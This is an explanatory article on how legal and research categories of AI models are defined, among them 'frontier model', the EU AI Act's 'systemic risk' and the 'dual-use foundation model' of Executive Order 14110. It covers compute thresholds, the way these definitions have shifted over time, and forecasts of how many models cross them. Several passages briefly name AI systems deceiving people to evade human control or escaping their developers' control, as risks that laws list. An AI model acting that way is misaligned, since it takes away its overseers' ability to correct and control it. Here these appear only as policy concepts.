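# How research uses regulatory categories for AI models, such as "frontier" and "dangerous capability"

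## What are regulatory categories of AI models, and what are they for?

A regulatory category of AI models is a class that lawmakers or officials define to decide which duties apply to whom. The best-known examples are the "frontier model" of several American state laws, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" of the European Union's AI Act, and the "dual-use foundation model" of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The terms are not synonyms, but their drafters all expected the most advanced general-purpose models to raise problems that lesser models do not, and wanted the heaviest duties to fall on the few companies building the most advanced ones.

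Researchers also use these regulatory terms to choose which models to test, to label what they tested, and to state conclusions about "frontier AI" in general. Regulations, by contrast, use them to assign duties. Whether one definition can serve both purposes depends on what the definitions contain and why their drafters wrote them that way.

### Why a law needs a category

Nobody can obey or enforce a duty without knowing which products it covers. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, describes what would happen if a statute used the term "frontier model" without defining it. Some companies would do more than the law required, to be safe. Others would unintentionally fall short and face penalties, and the confusion would harm the public through litigation and weaker protection.

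Regulators can classify many products by their use. European lawmakers did this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or education. This approach doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because its developer releases it before anyone knows what others will build on it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that can go into civilian or military machines. Regulators who want to classify general-purpose models need to use some feature of the models themselves.

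The feature used to define a category also determines which companies the law does not cover. The California legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws). It conceded that models from those smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that California may then need another law.

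Whether a model falls into one of these categories can now have large financial consequences for its provider. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

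### Training compute, capability evaluations and thresholds

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts its training text well, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Digital Magazin's *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, warns that people often confuse this unit with FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), which measures speed rather than total work, and that the mistake appears even in official documents.

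A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin reports the same figure, citing the Austrian regulator RTR.

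A capability evaluation tests what a finished model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or the separate steps of a cyberattack, and score the results. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything, and models have often been tested on different ones, so the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method puts all the models on one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A high ECI indicates broad ability, but the index does not directly measure whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

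A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which some further action is required. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they measure. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. Capability thresholds set a level of ability, and several developers use them in their own safety policies. Risk thresholds set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, American regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to determine decisions in this way.

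### The definitions

Four statutes and one executive order supply the definitions that matter most as of October 2026.

| Source | Category | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models; or a Commission decision that the model is equivalent. Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
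| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation model with training compute above 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model | Same as California | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier model | Same as California | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | Dual-use foundation model | Broad training data, generally self-supervised training, at least tens of billions of parameters, wide applicability, and high performance (actual or within easy reach by modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Revoked January 2025 |
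| Executive Order 14110, interim definition | Dual-use foundation model, for reporting duties | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for the three state laws. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's almost word for word. New York adopted this wording by amendment in March 2026. All three laws define a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that a developer can push a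 model over the threshold after its original training run, because the compute count includes later modifications.

Compute determines which models are covered in these states, but a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. The most extensive duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Two companies could therefore train identical models above 10^26 operations and have different duties. A researcher who samples "companies regulated under SB 53" may end up with a different list from one who samples "frontier models under SB 53".

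The European definition instead uses capability as the legal test and compute as evidence of it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but its provider may contest the classification by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the procedure. The Commission can also include models trained with less compute. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition is relative to the current frontier, with a fixed compute threshold added for convenience.

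Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The broad definition covered models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse such requests. The interim definition was a compute threshold that applied until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions. A model trained with 10^25 operations that gave real help with a weapon would have met only the broad definition, while a harmless general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 would have met only the interim one and still been subject to reporting requirements. A paper's use of the term is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which definition it uses.

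None of the three state laws defines "dangerous capability" as a category. A draft of SB 53 defined it, but the drafters then merged that definition into the one for "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user. Large developers must set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

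### Compute stands in for capability, and capability for risk

Lawmakers want to prevent harm, but harm is hard to measure in advance, so they count the calculations used to train a model. Compute thresholds use this count, called training compute, as a proxy (a quantity measured in place of the thing of interest) for capability, and they use capability as a proxy for risk.

Compute is linked to capability because models tend to become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. This link can weaken when developers find more efficient methods, so that a later model can do more with less computation. The link between capability and risk rests on the assumption that a model cannot help with an attack beyond its abilities. How much harm an ability leads to depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

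The chain is attractive because the more relevant quantities are harder to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure from records. Capability is more relevant, but evaluators can generally test it only on a finished model, and good tests are hard to build. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. Capability thresholds then mainly determine the safety measures, and risk thresholds help to set the capability thresholds.

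The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their original purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A developer who wants to avoid duties, for example, has a reason to stay just below the threshold. An earlier example of drift is the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "supercomputer" by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The unit of measurement itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

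When the executive order set the 10^26 threshold in 2023, the most capable models had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Nobody had experience with a model above the threshold, and the Institute for Law and AI gives this as at least part of the reason for the number. Nobody had found that models change character at 10^26 operations, but the threshold didn't require such a finding, because its purpose was to make developers report on whatever models came next.

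### What makes a definition good in law, and what makes one good in research

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) used European and American law to derive six requirements for legal definitions. A definition should not be over-inclusive (covering cases that do not need regulation) or under-inclusive (missing cases that do). It should be precise enough to settle whether a case falls under it and, in principle, understandable to people without expert knowledge. People should be able to apply it with little effort and with information they typically have, and it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett concluded that the term "artificial intelligence" fails the most important of these requirements, and that lawmakers should instead define scope by the sources of risk, which are technical approaches, applications and capabilities, preferably in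 combination.

None of Schuett's three alternatives passes every test either. Technical approaches, such as reinforcement learning, do well on precision and practicability but badly on over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Compute thresholds have much the same strengths and weaknesses. Schuett is more optimistic about capabilities, which he rates as precise and practicable. This seems at odds with the Institute for Law and AI's view that capabilities are far harder to measure than compute, but most of the difference comes from the examples used. Schuett had in mind yes-or-no abilities, such as whether a system can physically manipulate its surroundings. The frontier laws cover degrees of skill at hard tasks, for which the Institute's caution is more appropriate.

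California has written a similar preference into law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, are simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. A definition based on a compute count does well on the first two criteria.

Schuett treats over-inclusion as a defect because the principle of proportionality in EU law forbids more regulation than the objective requires. In practice, a legal category can tolerate a fair amount of over-inclusion if the first consequence is mild or there is a way to leave the category. A developer who files an unnecessary report has lost some time, and a European provider can rebut the presumption. Drafters can also choose which error they prefer, as they did in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that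 Governor Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version guarded against under-inclusion by covering models that either used more than 10^26 operations or had capabilities similar to what that amount of compute would have produced in 2024. The final version guarded against over-inclusion by requiring both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost. The drafters were worried about the same property in both versions, but they had since heard objections that the bill would stifle innovation.

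Scientific categories are judged by different standards. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose list of criteria Schuett mentions as lacking a legal perspective, held in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that a good scientific concept should be similar to the idea it replaces, exact, fruitful and simple, in roughly that order of importance. By "fruitful" he meant useful for stating general laws. In AI research, a fruitful category groups models that share a real property, so that a finding about some of them gives reason to expect the same of others. Social scientists use a related concept, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test or category measures what people say it measures. Other researchers must also be able to check which models belong to the category, or they cannot repeat the study.

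Legal and scientific standards both call for categories that are exact and that outsiders can check, though checking is easier for a regulator. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider, which a doctoral student usually cannot do. The standards differ in other respects. A regulator needs a sharp line because a duty either applies or does not, so the law can accept a threshold that separates a model at 0.99 × 10^26 operations from a very similar one at 1.01 × 10^26. A researcher has a serious objection to such a threshold, since nothing in the models changes at that point. A regulator also needs to classify a model before training begins. A researcher who studies finished models does not, and sorting them by compute alone would ignore everything that testing has revealed. The researcher can instead order them by ECI or by a test of the specific ability in question.

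Classification errors also have different consequences for regulators and researchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of models above a compute line and 20% of models below it can find and exploit software flaws unaided. Suppose also that this ability raises the rate of security incidents by an amount *d*, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. A regulator who uses the line burdens some models needlessly and misses others, which may be acceptable for a first filter. A researcher who compares the two groups to estimate the ability's effect finds a difference of (0.6 − 0.2) × *d*, or 0.4*d*, which is less than half the true effect. Studying more models would not correct the estimate, because the error comes from how the models are sorted. If the two shares were equal, the researcher would find no difference and might conclude that the ability does no harm.

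Legislators can accept a rough boundary for a regulatory category because they can amend it later and let providers contest their classification. The category still works if it puts mostly the right companies under scrutiny. Published findings have no similar procedure for contesting how a model is classified. When researchers write that "frontier models" behave in some way, readers will apply the claim to models the researchers never tested, relying on a boundary that someone else drew for another reason. The question is how accurate such findings are when researchers choose samples, name properties and state general conclusions using categories designed to assign duties.

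## Do researchers and regulators mean the same thing by "frontier" and "systemic risk"?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training compute exceeds a fixed amount. Researchers and companies used the word "frontier" before these laws existed, and they have meant several other things by it. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which has an older and different meaning in finance.

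### How "frontier AI" became linked with danger

As an adjective, "frontier" means pioneering, and the Oxford English Dictionary illustrates it with a 1955 sentence about guided missiles. For *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post, Brigitte Nerlich searched two databases for early uses of the phrase "frontier AI". In Nexis, which archives news articles, she found it from about 2018 onwards, often in Chinese outlets. *China Daily* reported in March 2018 that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". Scopus, which indexes academic articles, returned only nine results, the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese researchers about AI in medicine.

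These writers meant advanced research in general, not a class of models. Two databases cannot show who used the phrase first, and Nerlich notes that the question needs more research. Still, the early examples are evidence against the claim that OpenAI coined the term, made by Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the British government's AI summit.

The link between "frontier" and danger dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A few days later, three of them published a summary with a slightly different definition that added a threat to global security.

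The British government soon adopted that wording. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". By September it had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name with the definition from the July summary. Making Science Public shows this by setting the two texts side by side.

On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", with no mention of danger, so the term had acquired two quite different definitions in under three weeks. Read literally, the Forum's definition excluded every model then on the market, because no existing model can be more capable than the best existing one.

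The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas found three ways of defining a frontier model: by training compute, by capability relative to other models, and by dangerous capabilities. Even the compute definitions differ. One he quotes starts at 10^26 FLOP and another at 2 × 10^24, which is 50 times lower.

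### Four definitions, word by word

The most important word in Anderljung and colleagues' definition is "could". They chose it over "do" because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew what a model was able to do. In their judgement, the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to qualify, so a definition based on "do" would have covered none of them.

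When a definition uses "could", whether a model belongs to the class depends partly on what people know. A new model may belong in January because nobody has ruled out that it can help with a weapon. If thorough tests rule this out in March, the model arguably leaves the class, although it has not changed.

The word also makes it hard to tell which models qualify. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking for foundation models that advance the state of the art, starting with those trained with a very large amount of compute. They defined the category by danger but suggested using performance and compute to identify its members, which probably helps explain why people now use "frontier" for all three.

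Under the paper's definition, a frontier model must be adaptable to many tasks as well as dangerous. This excludes a system built only to find toxic molecules, such as the narrow drug-discovery system that researchers had set to search for them, which proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The paper excludes such systems because their harm is intended or at least foreseeable and more targeted rules would suit them better. It also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for use in regulation.

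The industry has changed its definition of a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed at least 12 months ago. The Forum uses this definition for its membership, and made it broader than "state of the art" so that more organisations could contribute.

The comparison may use ordinary benchmarks or "high-risk capability assessments", which test for dangerous skills. The definition gives no rule for combining the results, so a new model that beats every older model at programming but loses to several at chemistry may or may not count as a frontier model, depending on which tests one chooses.

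Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a similar definition to propose which companies should undergo independent safety audits. They define frontier AI to include general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art on a wide range of general benchmarks. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as tools it can use. They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition. Including systems changes what a researcher would count as frontier AI, because an older model that is too weak to qualify by itself may qualify as part of a system with better tools.

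The two definitions also use different points of comparison. Suppose that a year ago the best widely deployed model scored 60 on a set of benchmarks, while another developer's model scored 70 but was available only to a few partners. A model that scores 65 today is a frontier model by the Forum's definition, because it beats everything that was widely available a year ago. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, it is more than a year behind the state of the art if that term includes models with restricted access, which their wording leaves open. The definitions diverge further as more developers restrict access to their best models.

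Both definitions use time to measure a model's distance from the best model. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to this year's, so a model only slightly worse than the leader would be more than a year behind. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems would then qualify, but they still prefer capability to compute because it is more directly related to risk.

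In its public database of machine learning models, Epoch AI labels a model a "frontier model" if it was in the top five by training compute on its release date. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 138 have this label. The rule doesn't require generality, so a program that could only play Go would qualify if its developers had used enough compute to train it. The label is also permanent, so a model keeps it even after hundreds of others have been trained with more compute.

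The rule has varied. The documentation in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gave the top ten instead, and still did in June 2026. A model that ranked seventh at its release is therefore a frontier model only under the top-ten version. Two studies could both report using Epoch's frontier models but have different samples.

### A dangerous model that is two years behind

These definitions differ mainly in whether they use a fixed standard or compare models with each other, and in whether they concern danger or performance. Epoch uses compute as a proxy for performance. To see how much these differences matter, suppose that a developer releases a general-purpose model in October 2026. Its scores on general benchmarks only match the best from October 2024, but it can guide a person with no training through making a chemical weapon.

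| Definition | Fixed or relative | Danger or performance | Is this a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Fixed | Danger | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Relative | Performance, which may include performance on tests of dangerous skills | Not on general benchmarks, but possibly on a test of chemical-weapons skills |
| Brundage and colleagues | Relative | Performance | No |
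| Epoch AI | Relative, at release | Neither directly; training compute | Only if its training compute was in the top five |

Under the Forum's definition, the new model might qualify as frontier if no model in wide use for a year could give the same help, because it would then outperform them on that test. It would not qualify if several of them could, even though it is just as dangerous. Epoch ranks models by training compute, so an inefficient training run could put a mediocre model in the top five when a more efficient run would have left it out.

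Whether a model counts as frontier can also depend on its release date. If the developer had released the same model in October 2024, when its scores would have been the best in the world and its training run the largest, Epoch's database would still list it as a frontier model. It would have met the Forum's benchmarks in 2024 but would not meet them now. It would have been a frontier model all along under Anderljung and colleagues' definition.

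Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out systems that may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. They suggest that auditors could add separate thresholds for particular risks, so that meeting any one of them would bring a system into scope.

The problem is more serious for a law that uses a relative definition. The Institute for Law & AI's review warns of a regulatory gap around models that remain harmful after they are no longer among the best. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a larger and more varied set of people will presumably have access to models behind the frontier, which could widen the gap.

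The definitions also differ on a model that leads every general benchmark but that thorough testing has shown to be useless for causing severe harm. It is a frontier model under the definitions used by the Forum and by Brundage and colleagues, but it no longer meets a definition based on possible danger.

None of the four uses a fixed standard of performance, but "highly capable foundation model", a term some researchers prefer, does. The Institute for Law & AI's review defines it by high performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often at or above human level. Because the comparison is with human performance, a model stays in this class when better models appear.

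Regulators differ in the same way. The three American states use a fixed standard, while the AI Act, like the Forum, mainly compares models with each other.

The regulatory term closest in meaning to Anderljung and colleagues' "frontier" is "dual-use foundation model", from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order's broad definition gave three examples of dangerous abilities, concerning weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. All three are on the list that Anderljung and colleagues had published three months earlier, along with persuasive disinformation, which the order omitted. Searching legal texts for "frontier" would therefore miss the American text closest to the best-known research definition.

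### Systemic risk in finance and in the AI Act

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a connected system will spread to the rest. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 is a standard example. An American money market fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Frightened investors withdrew their money from similar funds. Companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans then had trouble borrowing, although many had no dealings with Lehman. The EU has used the term this way in its laws since 2010, when it created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for disruptions in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy.

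The AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer to the businesses that build on the model.

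The condition about spreading resembles the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance, since a flaw in one model can reach thousands of products. Finance has no equivalent to the condition about high-impact capabilities. A clearing house that settles payments between banks can pose a systemic risk because so many banks depend on it, even if it is not among the most advanced clearing houses.

A systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, a condition that Lenhart, Adams and colleagues call vague in a collection of commentaries published by Aspen Digital. Discrimination, manipulative design and plain errors can all affect society on a large scale, but older algorithms have produced them for decades. It is unclear whether they meet the condition when a general-purpose model produces them. People debated this question while preparing the EU's Code of Practice for these models. The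 final Code singled out four risks and left companies to identify any others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Researchers have interpreted "systemic risk" more broadly than the AI Act does. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues started from the Act but described systemic risks as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. They selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and derived 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to those risks. The categories range from environmental harm and structural discrimination to governance failures and loss of control. Their short description does not require high-impact capabilities, so it includes many risks that weaker models can also pose. Nor does it require failure to spread from one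 part of a system to another, as the meaning in finance does. Because the taxonomy is based on existing literature, it is good evidence of what researchers worry about, but it cannot show that the models in the Act's category are the ones that cause these harms.

Two hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, thousands of banks use the same small language model to assess loans, and in a recession it makes the same mistake for all of them. A bank supervisor would call this a systemic risk, and it fits Uuk and colleagues' description, but it would not count under the AI Act because a small model has no high-impact capabilities. In the second, one of the world's most capable models helps a group make a nerve agent that kills people in a single city. The Act's meaning covers this risk because the Code's list includes chemical weapons. A bank supervisor would not consider the attack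 a systemic event unless it disrupted the institutions around it.

The models "with systemic risk" under the Act would therefore be a poor sample for a study of how failures spread through connected businesses. The sample would include several models that few businesses depend on and could omit a cheap one that half an industry uses. Lenhart and colleagues report a related criticism from scholars, who argue that misinformation, bias, privacy violations and worker displacement arise from general-purpose models of every size.

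### Should the field settle on one term?

One can reasonably argue for keeping several terms. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes between definitions used to build AI, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. Engineers may want to classify models by their design or by how they were developed. People who study the effects on society usually gain more from definitions based on those effects or on particular risks. Maas doesn't try to find one definition that serves everyone, and he expects the variety to continue for some time.

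*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* reaches a similar conclusion in its practical advice on terminology. It recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment, "general-purpose AI" for models that can do many tasks, and "advanced AI" as a neutral default that the writer has to define. One specialist quoted in the paper also uses "high-risk systems" when the focus is on danger, and warns that these systems will not correspond perfectly to any of the other categories.

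Settling on one term too early can also do damage. The Institute for Law & AI's review gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. The drafters had worded the ban to fit the weapons they had in mind, so it did not cover the new system. A field that committed today to one compute-based or benchmark-based meaning of "frontier" would run a similar risk.

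Maas worries that without a common term, regulators and the public could be overwhelmed by parallel vocabularies. Courts often interpret a legal term by its ordinary meaning, so a judge may not read "frontier AI" as specialists do. Definitions can also change the results of research. The review cites Murdick and others, who found that the definition of AI research affects which measures people use to judge whether a country is ahead. A count of frontier developers in each country could depend just as much on the definition, since the Forum's and Epoch's would produce different lists.

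These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for variety supports having several words, each with its own meaning, much more than it supports having one word with several meanings, as with "frontier" and "systemic risk". An engineer and a regulator can use different categories without confusion if the names are different, but if the name is the same, neither has an obvious reason to check what the other meant.

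The sentence "frontier models could pose severe risks to public safety" is true by definition if "frontier" is used as Anderljung and colleagues define it. Brundage and colleagues use the word for whichever models performed best in the past year, so researchers would have to test those models to find out whether the sentence is true. A literature review that counted papers in agreement with the sentence would be counting definitions together with findings.

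## Do the categories keep their meaning and members over time?

Lawmakers can rewrite or repeal the definition of a regulatory category, much as developers revise the categories in their own safety policies. A category can also gain members while its wording stays the same, because developers keep releasing models that meet the definition. Both kinds of change have happened repeatedly since 2023, so two studies that use the same term a few years apart may describe quite different sets of models.

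### How the American definitions changed

The 10^26 threshold has lasted longer than most of the rules that used it. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order applied it to "dual-use foundation models". In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, applied it to "covered models". In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, applied it to "controlled models". In September 2025, California's SB 53 used it to define "frontier models".

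Only the last of these is still in force. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In May 2025 the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Framework, days before companies had to start complying.

The executive order's compute threshold for general-purpose models may never have covered a released model. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. A researcher studying dual-use foundation models under that definition would have had no publicly known general-purpose model to test.

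Regulators can also drop a category after research has used it. On 24 April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the Diffusion Framework. The Department of Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Framework less than three weeks later. The forecast for the framework's 10^26 threshold is still useful because state laws use the same number, but "controlled model" is no longer a category in force.

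SB 1047's definition of a covered model changed as the bill was revised. Under the May 2024 version, a model could qualify by meeting either the 10^26 compute threshold or a performance condition. The performance condition would have covered more models over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute.

The final version replaced this alternative with an additional requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the cost condition made no difference at first, since a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. But the price of computation tends to fall, so the condition would have excluded more and more models over time.

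Suppose, for illustration, that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and that the price falls by 30% a year. By 2028 the same computation would cost $24 million, and a developer would have to use about 4.2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The cost condition would then have more than quadrupled the effective compute threshold, although the text would still give 10^26. A model trained that year with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost $48 million, so the May version would cover it but the final version would not.

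The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost condition. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought a cheap but very capable model into the category. A study of "covered models under SB 1047" would need to specify which version of the bill it used, because one version's definition would have expanded over time and the other's would have narrowed.

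New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change before taking effect. It originally had a $100 million cost condition too, and it covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Removing the cost condition widened the category to include cheaper models above 10^26 operations, while removing the distillation provision narrowed it. By April, a paper from early 2026 that classified models under the RAISE Act could therefore omit some models the Act now covered and include others it no longer covered.

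### Has the European Commission moved its threshold?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend certain parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. This wording leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary, even though "shall" sounds like an obligation.

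The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026. The consolidated text of that date still gives 10^25 and shows no amendment to the article, although the Digital Omnibus, a package of other changes to the AI Act, had just entered into force.

Governments had been asking for a change for at least a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September. By February 2026, the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months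 later, it still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The delay matters because the two parts of the EU definition change at different speeds. The capability standard rises whenever a better model appears, while the compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since legislators set it in 2023. A model just above the threshold therefore becomes less likely over time to meet the standard that the threshold is supposed to indicate. Its provider can contest the classification, but the model stays in the category until the challenge succeeds.

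### How many models will cross a fixed threshold?

Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from the total amount of computation available for AI and divides it among models. They used two estimates of how fast this total grows each year: 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip production and investment, and 6.3-fold, from the historical record of training compute. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1-fold growth, and acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

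They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this computation on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023 to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest training run accounted for about 90% of all training compute. They let the largest run's share vary between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

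The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

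The top two rows are running totals, which can never fall, while the bottom row counts only new models. It is fairer to compare the bottom row with the yearly increases in those totals. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, and the number above 10^26 FLOP rises from 7 to 34. This makes the contrast with the bottom row smaller, but it is still large.

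Epoch AI reached similar numbers by a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of training, then estimated how many other models would be trained at various fractions of that size. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 at the end of 2026. It projects 235 by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one.

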